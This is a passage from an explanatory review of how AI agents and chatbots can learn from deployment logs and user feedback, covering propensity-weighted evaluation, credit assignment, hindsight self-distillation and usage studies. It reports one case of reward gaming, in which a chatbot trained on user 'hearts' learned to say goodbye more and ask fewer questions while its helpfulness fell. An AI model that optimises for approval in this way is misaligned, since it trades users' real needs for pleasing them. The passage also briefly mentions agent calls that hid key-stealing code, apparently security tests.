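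Some of the narrowness came from the algorithms. The Decision Service used a simple linear model, which could not connect a click to anything beyond the features it was given. When Li and colleagues cut their data to 1%, the best algorithm was one that applied what it learned about one article to others, and its lead over the simple algorithm grew to 20%. A language model can relate a user's reaction to what it has read, so the lesson might apply more widely.

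### Where the correction fails

Inverse propensity scoring fails if the log leaves out whatever determined the choice. If the developer of the coding agent had not recorded the propensity for each project, and had assumed 0.5 throughout because the agent offered 500 edits of each kind, the estimates would be 340/0.5/1000 = 68% for large edits and 210/0.5/1000 = 42% for small ones, the same misleading figures as pooling gives.

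When users choose which language model to use, the reasons for their choice often also affect the result. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study logs of such choices in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*. For example, a developer might use one assistant for familiar code and another for a difficult repository, but familiarity and difficulty also affect whether the code works. If the log omits these factors, no amount of such data can separate their effects from the effect of the model.

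Jin and Syrgkanis propose running a small experiment that randomly assigns models to users to learn how users rate a given output in a given context. The developer then reruns each model on stored prompts and uses those ratings to score its outputs. The large log only makes the estimates more precise. However, their proof covers only single replies. In a longer conversation, the user's unrecorded circumstances affect what they type next, and therefore what the model produces.

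The formula also can't estimate the value of an action that the agent never tried. If the agent had never offered a large edit in a hard project, the large edit's score would be 400/1000 = 40%, as if all such edits would have failed. The estimate is almost as unreliable for actions the agent rarely tried. If the agent offered large edits in 1% of hard projects, there would be five records, each with a weight of 100, and a single kept edit would move the estimate by ten percentage points. Bottou and colleagues discard records with extreme weights and widen the margin of error to account for the discarded records. Their method also shows whether the analyst needs more data of the same kind or more varied actions.

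Occasionally the result of one action reveals what the other actions would have done. Microsoft's cloud service used to wait ten minutes before it restarted an unresponsive machine. Its logs could therefore be used to work out what would have happened after any shorter wait, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a better policy would waste 19% less time. A coding agent that runs every test also learns what it would have found by running only some of them. Either system loses some of this information once it starts to wait less or run fewer tests.

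User overrides cause another kind of error. MSN's editors sometimes locked an article in place, and a typical system would record the editors' choice alongside the algorithm's probability for its own choice. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this by overriding 10% of the actions in a training log. The estimate of the policy's performance from that log was wrong by a factor of three, while the estimate from correct logs was within 5%. An agent's log would contain the same error if a user rewrote a command before approving it and the log kept only the final version.

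A developer can avoid this by recording what the agent proposed and treating the user's decision as part of the outcome. The log then shows what happens when an agent proposes a command to a person who can refuse, but not what would happen if the agent ran the command unsupervised. If users block the deletions that look dangerous, the log will contain results only for deletions they thought were safe, so deleting files will look safer than it is.

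When users fix results outside the log, the recorded reward is wrong. Suppose users keep 60% of small edits and 50% of large ones, but later rewrite a quarter of the small edits they kept, because those edits did not finish the job, and none of the large ones. Only 45% of small edits then last, compared with 50% of large ones. Small edits would still look better in the log, and no weighting of the logged data would reveal the mistake.

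The estimates also apply only to the kinds of tasks that users hand over. As people come to trust an agent, they may give it harder work. If hard projects rose from 50% of the total to 90%, the share of edits that users keep from an agent that always offers small ones would fall from 60% to 36% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30%), although the agent had not changed. A developer who looked only at the trend might retrain an agent that was working well.

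### Known probabilities, little exploration

With a language model, unlike most systems, the developer can know the propensities exactly. The model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens.

The probability of the exact text a model wrote is too specific to be of much use. If a model writes a 200-token edit and gives each token a probability of 95%, the probability of the exact edit is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. The developer wants to know how likely the model was to offer any large edit, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would count as one. They can estimate this by having the model write, say, 100 drafts from the same starting point and counting how many are large edits.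 That uses computing time but doesn't bother the user.

The drafts may also be almost identical in substance. If 998 of 1,000 drafts rewrite the same function in slightly different words, the model has tried hardly any alternative actions. Reinforcement learning tends to make this worse, because it favors actions that have already earned rewards.

Many logs do not include propensities. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a 23-session pilot in which a language-model coach chose which tool and style to use. The researchers had to estimate the propensities afterwards with a separate statistical model. Its probabilities were off by an average of about 16 percentage points for tools and 5 for styles. Users rated only some of the turns, and the researchers did not claim an unbiased estimate of the coach's long-term value.

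*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) deals with logs that may come from several unknown models. Averaging the results in such a log gives a badly biased estimate of how a new model would perform, so the researchers train a simulator on the log and run the new model in it. This avoids the need for propensities, but Li and colleagues rejected simulators for their own problem because they add biases. A simulator also brings back the artificial environment that deployment data was supposed to replace.

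A developer could deliberately make the agent try more varied actions. MSN could do this with little harm, because a visitor who sees a dull headline loses only a few seconds. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that interact with people, notes that exploration can harm or burden users, or drive them away. An agent that deleted a customer's database to learn the effect would harm and burden the customer, and probably drive them away.

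MSN and Yahoo also had editors, so even a random choice was acceptable. An agent's developer could similarly randomize only between reasonable options, such as whether to ask a question before starting or whether to run the tests before or after an edit. The agent would gain reliable knowledge about those choices, but very little about the riskiest actions.

### Crediting one step in a long task

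Gazi and colleagues describe a contextual bandit as a decision process with only one step. An agent's session has many steps, so an analyst who uses an old model's log to evaluate a new model must take the ratio of the two models' probabilities at each step and multiply these ratios together.

These products quickly become unstable. Suppose a session has 50 steps, and at each step the old model chose between two options with equal probability. If the new model chooses one of the options 60% of the time, a standard rule of thumb (divide the number of logged sessions by the average squared weight) implies that about seven logged sessions are worth as much as one session with the new model. If the new model chooses one option 80% of the time, nearly five million logged sessions are needed to match one session with the new model.

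However, the ratio is 1 at every step where the two models behave identically, so those steps drop out of the calculation. A developer can therefore randomize one decision, such as whether the agent reads the documentation first, and leave the rest of its policy unchanged. As in an A/B test, the developer can then attribute a clear difference in final results to that decision, even if the result arrives 40 steps later. But the other 49 choices add noise, so the developer needs many sessions to learn about a single decision.

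Training has to assign credit to every step at once. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, identifies this as the field's central technical problem. Cursor's basic method shares out one final reward across the steps. Judging each step separately is more precise in principle, but those estimates are noisy too.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two, weighting each step's separate score according to how improbable the model's response was. It had the highest average success rate of the methods compared in tests on simulated household tasks and a simulated shopping site. The idea is reasonable, since the model's choice could have made a difference at a step where it might easily have done something else. But a model can also be confidently wrong, and the step that made the session fail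 would then look routine.

*Self-Credit* (2026) has the agent write summaries as it works and cite the turns it considers critical. The training program then compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same task, and gives more credit to the ones that seem to have helped. The method outperformed strong alternatives on difficult search and research tasks, but it depends on repeated attempts at the same task, which live use rarely provides.

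A user who watches the agent work can provide some of the missing information. If they interrupt at turn 12 to point out that the agent is editing the wrong file, the developer learns which step to blame without needing other attempts. The user may be mistaken and will not notice every error, but a mid-session correction is much more specific than a verdict at the end.

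## How is a user's reply or correction turned into a training signal?

In a training environment, a coding agent's reward is the pass or fail result of a test suite. Users rarely give feedback that can serve directly as a reward. They write "that's the wrong file", ask for the same thing again, repair the work themselves or close the window. To train on these reactions, a developer must convert them into a form the training algorithm can use, and each method of conversion loses different information.

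In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Another 27% retried a request with some feedback on the previous answer, 5% retried without adding anything, and 1% expressed satisfaction. Users gave corrective feedback about 20 times as often as praise. After the fifth turn, feedback made up 83% of messages.

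### Predicting which answers users will like

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold an answer to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned these hearts into a reward. The researchers chose hearts because their meaning is clear and people who give them tend to come back. New users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of answers on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, though the researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day.

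Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of answers, so a model trained directly on them would almost never get a reward. Han and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to estimate how likely an answer is to get a heart, using a million conversations in which they raised the share of answers with hearts to 10%. Given one answer that got a heart and one that did not, the reward model scores the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten new versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in A/B tests.

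The researchers then used the reward model to train a chatbot based on Meta's Llama 3. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Two other reward models, trained on the judgments of paid annotators, scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

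Han and colleagues tested all three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million answers, the moderate version about 1,097 (9.7% more), and the aggressive version about 1,280 (28% more). The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million answers. This interval is probably too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, while Meta randomized by user and a few enthusiastic users can leave many hearts. The moderate version's gain could therefore be due to chance, but the aggressive version's gain is much harder to explain that way.

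Despite these gains, the average helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the aggressive version, because users often give a heart when a conversation ends warmly. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

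Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. From the hearts, the model learns what pleases people when they read an answer. Someone can give a recipe a heart because they like the look of it, before cooking it, so the signal contains no information about how the dish turned out.

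### Reading the next message

Rating a reply with a heart takes extra effort, but many users send another message anyway. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton framework for training an agent while people use it, has a judge model read each of the agent's actions together with whatever came next. The judge scores the action +1, −1 or 0. For example, it might give −1 if the user repeats the request and +1 if a test passes. The judge can score the same action several times, and the majority score becomes the reward.

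This signal can teach an agent about the effects of its actions as well as the user's wishes, because the judge also reads error messages and tool output. In simulated environments, Wang and colleagues added the judge's votes on individual steps to the usual reward for the final result. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on math problems that the agent solved with tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks in a graphical interface, but they measured the interface score on the same tasks they used for training.

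Wang and colleagues tested learning from conversation only on simulated users. A language model played a student doing homework, a teaching assistant grading it and a teacher writing comments on it. The student wanted text without bold type or numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted grading at least 100 tokens long, and the teacher wanted warm phrases. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's first answer matched the user's preference three times in a row. When the three users shared a model, training on the votes alone took an average of 14.1 sessions, while two systems that store notes about users took 14.5 and 14.9. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but a program could quickly check these preferences, whereas real users' wishes are often vaguer and change.

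### Turning a complaint into a preference

Reducing a user's reply to a vote of −1 loses most of what the user wrote. If someone asks for a report on the housing market and then writes "could you add some figures?", the reply also describes a better answer fairly precisely. Jin and colleagues give the model its original answer and the user's reply and ask it to rewrite the answer. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer, y⁺, and the original becomes the rejected one, y⁻.

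They then train on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which does not need a numerical reward. Let Δ⁺ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model in training is to write y⁺ than a frozen copy of the original model is, and let Δ⁻ be the same quantity for y⁻. Training raises

log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. At the start the two models are identical, so Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are both 0. Training then makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original answer. The model also receives a summary of the user's long-term preferences, which another prompt extracts from the user's past conversations.

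Jin and colleagues used stored chats from WildChat. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, they kept the users' messages but had Llama 3.1 8B, the model they wanted to train, write new answers to fit the surrounding conversation. The training data therefore paired users' complaints about ChatGPT's answers with answers that no user had seen. The pairs can still be useful examples of what people ask for, but they don't record how users responded to the model's own answers.

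For evaluation, a judge model compared each answer with ChatGPT's original answer, using the user's history to decide which one that user would prefer. The untrained Llama model won 32.5% of the comparisons, and the model trained on the rewrites won 52.0%. Jin and colleagues also trained a control model on answers that Llama had regenerated without the old answer or the user's feedback, and it won 46.3%. Only 5.7 of the 19.5 points of improvement therefore came from using the feedback. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction following, the control did almost as well as the model trained on the rewrites (34.7% against 35.2%), so the feedback mattered most for fitting answers to particular people.

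A second method covers requests that got no reply. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them using the user's summary, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. This method won 51.3% of the comparisons, against 47.9% when the reward model did not get the summary. Ten human raters preferred models trained with either method to the untrained one about three-quarters of the time.

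Most of these complaints express what the user wanted. To test complaints that point out a mistake, Jin and colleagues simulated users who told a model which step of a math solution was wrong but did not correct it. Training on the revised solutions raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users located each error using existing human labels, so they were much more reliable than a typical customer.

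### Answering with hindsight

A language model can often fix an answer after reading a user's complaint, which means it was already able to write the better answer. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train the model to write that answer without the complaint.

Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. The trainer runs the model on its own answer twice. The first time, the model receives only x. The second time, the prompt also includes o, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. For each token yᵢ in the answer, the trainer calculates

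Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)],

where y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before that token. Aᵢ is positive if knowing the reply makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. It takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient.

In one example, a user asks the model to answer YES or NO to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user writes "I said YES or NO only". Suppose that without the complaint, the model gave "YES" a probability of 70%, then gave the comma 60% and ending the answer 30%. With the complaint in the prompt, it gives "YES" 77%, the comma 5% and ending the answer 90%. The comma's score is log(0.05/0.60) = −2.5 and the score for "YES" is log(0.77/0.70) = +0.1, so training makes the comma much less likely and "YES" slightly more likely. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the model also becomes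 more likely to stop after "YES" the next time someone asks for a one-word answer.

The same update follows from a training objective:

L = Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the bar means that training treats the second set as a fixed target. The loss is zero when the model would write the same thing with or without the complaint. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself. Self-distillation eases credit assignment within an answer because every token has its own score.

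Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the method. They assume that users choose replies according to a hidden reward, and that the model interprets a reply as a perfect Bayesian reasoner would. The average of the log ratio for the whole answer then equals the hidden reward minus a correction term. But the second assumption doesn't fit the water example. A Bayesian who read "I said YES or NO only" would infer that the previous answer was probably wordy, which makes "YES, water is wet" more likely, not less. The method works because the prompt presents the reply as guidance for a new answer. They acknowledge that the assumptions are idealized, and the experiments are better evidence than the argument.

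For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 stored conversations, containing about 50,000 exchanges, from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations in which users gave feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data were not on-policy, and the records lacked the probabilities needed to correct for this. Training on them still raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's small open model, from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores on the four other main tests rose by 0.8 to 2.5 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult math and coding prompts. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the stored answers lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the gains did not come from copying those answers.

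A second set of experiments used simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual explanations, a judge preferred the trained model's answers more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. The same model, Qwen3-8B, played both the user and the judge, and was told to ignore factual accuracy when judging. The experiment therefore shows that the method can change a model's style quickly, but not that the answers remain correct.

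OpenClaw-RL uses a similar technique alongside its votes. If the user's reply contains a correction, the judge condenses it into a short hint, and the agent trains toward what it would have written with the hint. In the experiment with the student, the assistant and the teacher, hints alone took 29.7 sessions, votes alone took 14.1 and the combination took 10.3. Hints contain more information than votes, but many replies don't contain a usable correction. When each user had a separate model, the combination lost its advantage, taking 15.0 sessions against 15.1 for both systems that store notes.

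What the model learns from hindsight depends on the user's reply. "Make it more formal" expresses a preference, while "this crashes on empty files" describes how the code behaved. But even with a crash report, the model trains toward its own guess at the fix, without anyone running the new code. If the model misdiagnoses the crash, training reinforces the misdiagnosis.

### How much of the feedback is noise?

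Users complain about good answers, change their minds, ask for things the model should refuse and test it for fun. Such random errors mainly slow learning. If 20% of a judge's votes are wrong, with the same error rate for good and bad answers, the average difference in votes between good and bad answers shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 60% of its true size. A developer then needs about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as much data to detect it. A company with millions of users can collect that much.

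Systematic errors are worse, because more data only make the model more confident in the wrong lesson. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering out such examples made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. Hearts for goodbyes are another systematic error, which Meta would not have fixed by collecting more hearts.

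An experiment with stored chats gives some idea of how much filtering matters. WildFeedback keeps about 3% of WildChat's conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues repeated their training on a random sample of WildChat the same size as their selection from WildFeedback.

| Test (Qwen3-8B) | Before training | Filtered chats | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
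| Following precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard math and coding prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The random chats produced about half of the gain on the first two tests and almost no gain or a small loss on the others. Self-distillation is fairly robust to irrelevant replies. If a user asks for an email and then writes "What is 27*4?", the arithmetic question hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

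The method of Jin and colleagues was much more fragile. Without quality filtering, training on the rewrites improved win rates by 2.5 points on the user-based evaluation and 3.3 points on standard tests. With filtering, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. The filter used reward models to discard rewrites that scored below the original answer or were of low quality overall, so much of the improvement depended on how those models scored the changes users asked for. Such a filter can remove silly requests, but it may also remove a correct complaint that the reward model scores wrongly, such as an expert's correction about an obscure tax rule. Corrections like that are among the most valuable that deployment could provide.

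Some apparent noise in user feedback is real disagreement between users. Jin and colleagues looked at 5,000 WildChat users and found that 50% preferred long, informative answers while 36% preferred concise ones. The same answer could therefore draw a complaint from one person and thanks from another. A model trained to fit the average preference learns a compromise, unless it also has information about who is asking. Even so, training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10 users.

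The feedback also comes only from users who reply. Even in WildFeedback, about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations consisted of one prompt and one answer. The record of such a conversation doesn't show whether the user left because the answer was perfect or because it was useless.

### Learning from what the user ended up with

Instead of interpreting users' remarks, a developer can look at what they do with the agent's work. Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, suggests code at the cursor, much as Cursor Tab does. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains CodeBuddy's model to predict the code that ends up in that spot.

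Suppose a programmer's cursor is between a line that sets a total to zero and a line that returns the total. CodeBuddy records the text before and after the cursor as two anchors and suggests a loop that adds up all the orders. The programmer accepts the loop and then changes it to skip canceled orders. CodeBuddy waits while both anchors remain in the file and the cursor stays between them. When the programmer moves to another file or changes an anchor, CodeBuddy takes the code between the anchors as the final version.

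This code often contains more than the programmer needed at the moment of the request, so a large language model cuts it down to the next logical piece, such as one line or one function call. Another check removes examples with broken syntax, passwords or malicious code, and examples where the context and the final code give conflicting evidence about whether the assistant should have suggested anything. Some of the remaining examples have an empty target, which teaches the model to make no suggestion. With 50,000 examples, one empty target for every ten others worked best, because too many made the model suggest too little. Dong and colleagues also used fewer very short completions, which the model could already write, and more medium-length ones.

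The training itself is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It minimizes

L = −Σₜ log P(cₜ | text before, text after, c₍<ₜ₎),

where cₜ is token t of the trimmed final code. Unlike a vote, this shows the model exactly what it should have written.

Dong and colleagues tested Echo on live users, including over 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud who used CodeBuddy each day. Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. This is a before-and-after comparison, not the result of a randomized test, although the researchers used A/B tests to help choose the mixture of training data. During those months, they also repeatedly revised how they extracted, trimmed and mixed the data, and the programmers and their projects may have changed.

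Like Tab, the model can also raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. The share of all code that the assistant wrote is a useful check, and it rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. The acceptance rate rose by 39%, so if the total amount of code and the average length of accepted suggestions stayed the same, the assistant contributed about 9% more code with about 22% fewer suggestions. As with Tab, much of the gain probably came from interrupting people less, although Echo's users also got somewhat more help.

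The results for users outside Tencent are more convincing in one respect, because Dong and colleagues compared two named models, one trained on static data and one trained with Echo. The acceptance rate was 25.0% for the first and 37.6% for the second, and the second did better in every listed group of programming languages, by between 10 and 17 percentage points. The assistant's share of the code was also higher with the second model, at 40.6% against 36.1%. The model trained with Echo had evidently learned more than the habits of Tencent's own engineers. But Dong and colleagues do not explain how they decided which users got which model, so differences between the groups of users or the periods could account for part of the gap. The test also shows transfer only from some programmers to others doing the same task.

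The evidence that more data will keep improving the model is weaker. Dong and colleagues trained on 30,000 to 200,000 Python examples and found that scores tended to rise without leveling off, apart from some outliers. They measured this with BLEU, the overlap in wording between the model's output and a reference text, rather than with live users. The datasets were also small compared with real use. At 273 requests per user per day, 10,000 users send about 2.7 million requests a day, more than ten times the number of examples in the largest dataset. These results do not support their description of deployment as an "inexhaustible data engine".

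The final code is a richer target than a keypress, but it is less interventional. The training example contains the context and the code the programmer left there, but not the model's own suggestion. If the programmer ignored the suggestion and typed something else, Echo is closer to learning from text that people wrote, except that the text is fresh, private and tied to the exact moment when the assistant could have helped.

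The method also doesn't show what the code did. It extracts the code when the programmer leaves the spot, which can be before anyone has run the program. Dong and colleagues argue that programmers will leave correct code behind because they are responsible for the result, but concede that the final version may be a quick hack. They hope to extend the method to agents, whose work would leave a series of changed files. If that work lasted days or weeks, it would be harder to tell which actions contributed to the final result.

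### Writing the lessons down first

All of these methods depend mainly on a user's reaction, but an agent can also learn from how its environment responds. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) have a model study a record of its actions and their results, write down general lessons and then train on those lessons.

In the first of two stages, the model reads the records one at a time, along with the lessons it has already written, and adds one or two lessons after each record. The researchers prompt it to work out the rules of the environment and what leads to success, and to leave out anything that applies only to one case. They repeat this stage ten times with different random choices, which gives ten sets of lessons.

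In the second stage, a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher. The teacher's prompt contains a set of lessons, e, and a situation from the records, x, while the model in training gets only x. The model writes a response, y, and training minimizes the average over its tokens of

KL( π(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x, y₍<ₜ₎) ).

The objective is almost the same as in hindsight self-distillation, with the written lessons in place of the user's reply. The model learns to act as it would if it were given the lessons. Because each training example is a single response to a stored situation, the developer does not need access to the user's computer. The developer can then release the improved model, collect new records and repeat the process.

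Dong and colleagues present the method as a way to learn from deployment, but they tested it only in simulation, on two text games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid while avoiding two holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. They removed the rules from the instructions, so the model had to discover them by playing. After every move, the game returned a text description of the result and an updated map.

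On Sokoban, the untrained model, a version of Qwen3-4B, solved 7.5% of new maps. It solved 10.9% with the raw records of earlier games in its prompt and 18.2% with the written lessons. After training on the lessons, it solved 21.4% without any notes in the prompt, but after training on the raw records it solved only 7.8%. On Frozen Lake, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved from 7.3% to 31.1% after training on lessons from its own games. Training on lessons that the larger Qwen3-4B had written from its games raised it to only 22.7%, possibly because they involved strategies the smaller model could not carry out. Training did little harm to the model's general ability to follow instructions.

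Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to learning what an action does to the world. The model chose each move and the game returned the result, which did not depend on any user's preferences. The model writes its lessons without an answer key, so they can be wrong, but further play can expose the errors.

The games also make this much easier than real work would. Every map follows the same rules, so a lesson from one map applies to all the others, whereas a lesson from one company's billing system may be false at the next company. The games show the result of each move immediately and in plain words, but a deployed agent's records often end before the outcome is known.

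## How broad and consequential is the work of deployed agents?

Training on users' reactions can only teach a model about the tasks that users bring. If most of those tasks are small edits to code, deployment repeats what training environments already cover. The companies that run agents can best see what people use them for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an unusually detailed study in February 2026, and newer figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show what changed over the following months.

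### One million actions

An agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that edits files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their own products. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they had Claude classify each one from its context.

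Nearly 50% of the calls were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and online retail came next, each with no more than a few percent. By Claude's judgment, 73% of the calls had a person in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval for certain actions. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

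Counting calls exaggerates software's share of the work, because coding agents make long series of calls. If coding tasks take 20 calls on average and other tasks take 5, software could account for half of all calls but only a fifth of tasks.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) counted systems instead. They surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams. The deployed systems covered 26 fields, led by technology (48%), finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%); some systems counted in more than one. One prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, and another helps engineers sort through reports of failures. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks, and a system with a few hundred users counted as much as one with a million. The two studies are compatible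 if agents work in many fields but do only a little in most of them.

That is less of a problem for training than it seems, because a developer can give extra weight to rare kinds of work. A bigger obstacle is that Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API calls into sessions. It can see an agent update a sales record, but not what happened ten steps later. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but these are overwhelmingly about software. The API data, which cover the widest range of work, are therefore the least useful for learning what an action led to.

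Some of the riskiest calls may not have been real. Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. One of the riskiest groups, averaging 6.0, consisted of attempts to hide code that steals access keys. Anthropic believes many such calls were security tests, and it could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever went through. Other groups look more like the experience that simulations lack, such as moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory (4.8), retrieving patients' medical records (4.4) and releasing fixes to live web applications (3.6). The researchers left out any group with too few calls or customers, so the most unusual uses do not appear. The study covers only one provider, and agents built on other companies' models may do different work.

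### How long agents work alone

In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn length stayed at about 45 seconds, with little change over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

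The number of actions is a more informative measure of experience than time, since a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100, so a typical session contained roughly 40 actions. The analysis excluded non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of total use and may involve longer chains of actions.

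The researchers also estimated that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and that Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. These sessions therefore contain plenty of interventional experience about how to carry out tasks, but much less about which tasks are worth doing.

People are also giving agents bigger jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. They had a model read users' requests and estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The sample included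 only individual accounts that allowed training on their data, so OpenAI could in principle learn from these requests.

Heavier use could explain part of this rise. If 1% of all requests are eight-hour tasks, someone who sends 2 requests a month has a 2% chance of sending at least one such task, and someone who sends 30 has a 26% chance, even though the requests are no harder. The estimates also measure what people asked for, not whether Codex managed it. In Anthropic's June study, researchers estimated what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace, a measure that does not automatically rise with heavier use. The average rose by 27% in about six months, which suggests that tasks are growing, but more slowly than the Codex figures imply.

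Anthropic argues that users still give agents less freedom than the models can handle. The longest turns grew steadily longer instead of jumping with each new model. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If Anthropic is right, agents could get longer tasks just because people trust them more.

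### Is the range of work growing?

Two studies tracked agents' mix of work over time. Anthropic's June study sorted Claude Code sessions by their main activity. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents and used download records, where these existed, to track which kinds were popular. Stein separated tools that only read or analyze data from action tools, which make changes such as editing a file or sending an email.

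| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions that fix broken code | 33% (October 2025) | 19% (April 2026) |
| Claude Code sessions that operate software | 14% (October 2025) | 21% (April 2026) |
| Claude Code sessions that write documents or analyze data | about 10% (October 2025) | about 20% (April 2026) |
| Action tools' share of agent tool downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% (February 2026) |

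Operating software means deploying, configuring and monitoring it. These actions affect systems that people may already depend on, so the increase in operating software matters more to how consequential the experience is than the increase in documents does.

According to Stein, the growth in action tools came mostly from general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. These make up only 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. An agent with a browser can now do much of what a person can do online, but agents may still be used mostly for software work, since software tools accounted for 90% of downloads. Downloads also don't show whether a tool was used after it was installed, and Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect developers trying things out.

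The number of users outside software is growing quickly from a low base. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported over 5 million weekly Codex users. About 20% were knowledge workers, whose jobs center on documents and data, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. If developers doubled while knowledge workers quadrupled, the knowledge workers' share would rise from 20% to 33%. OpenAI also reports that the number of non-developers using Codex through organizations grew 189-fold after August 2025, but the multiple is that large mostly because there were so few at the start.

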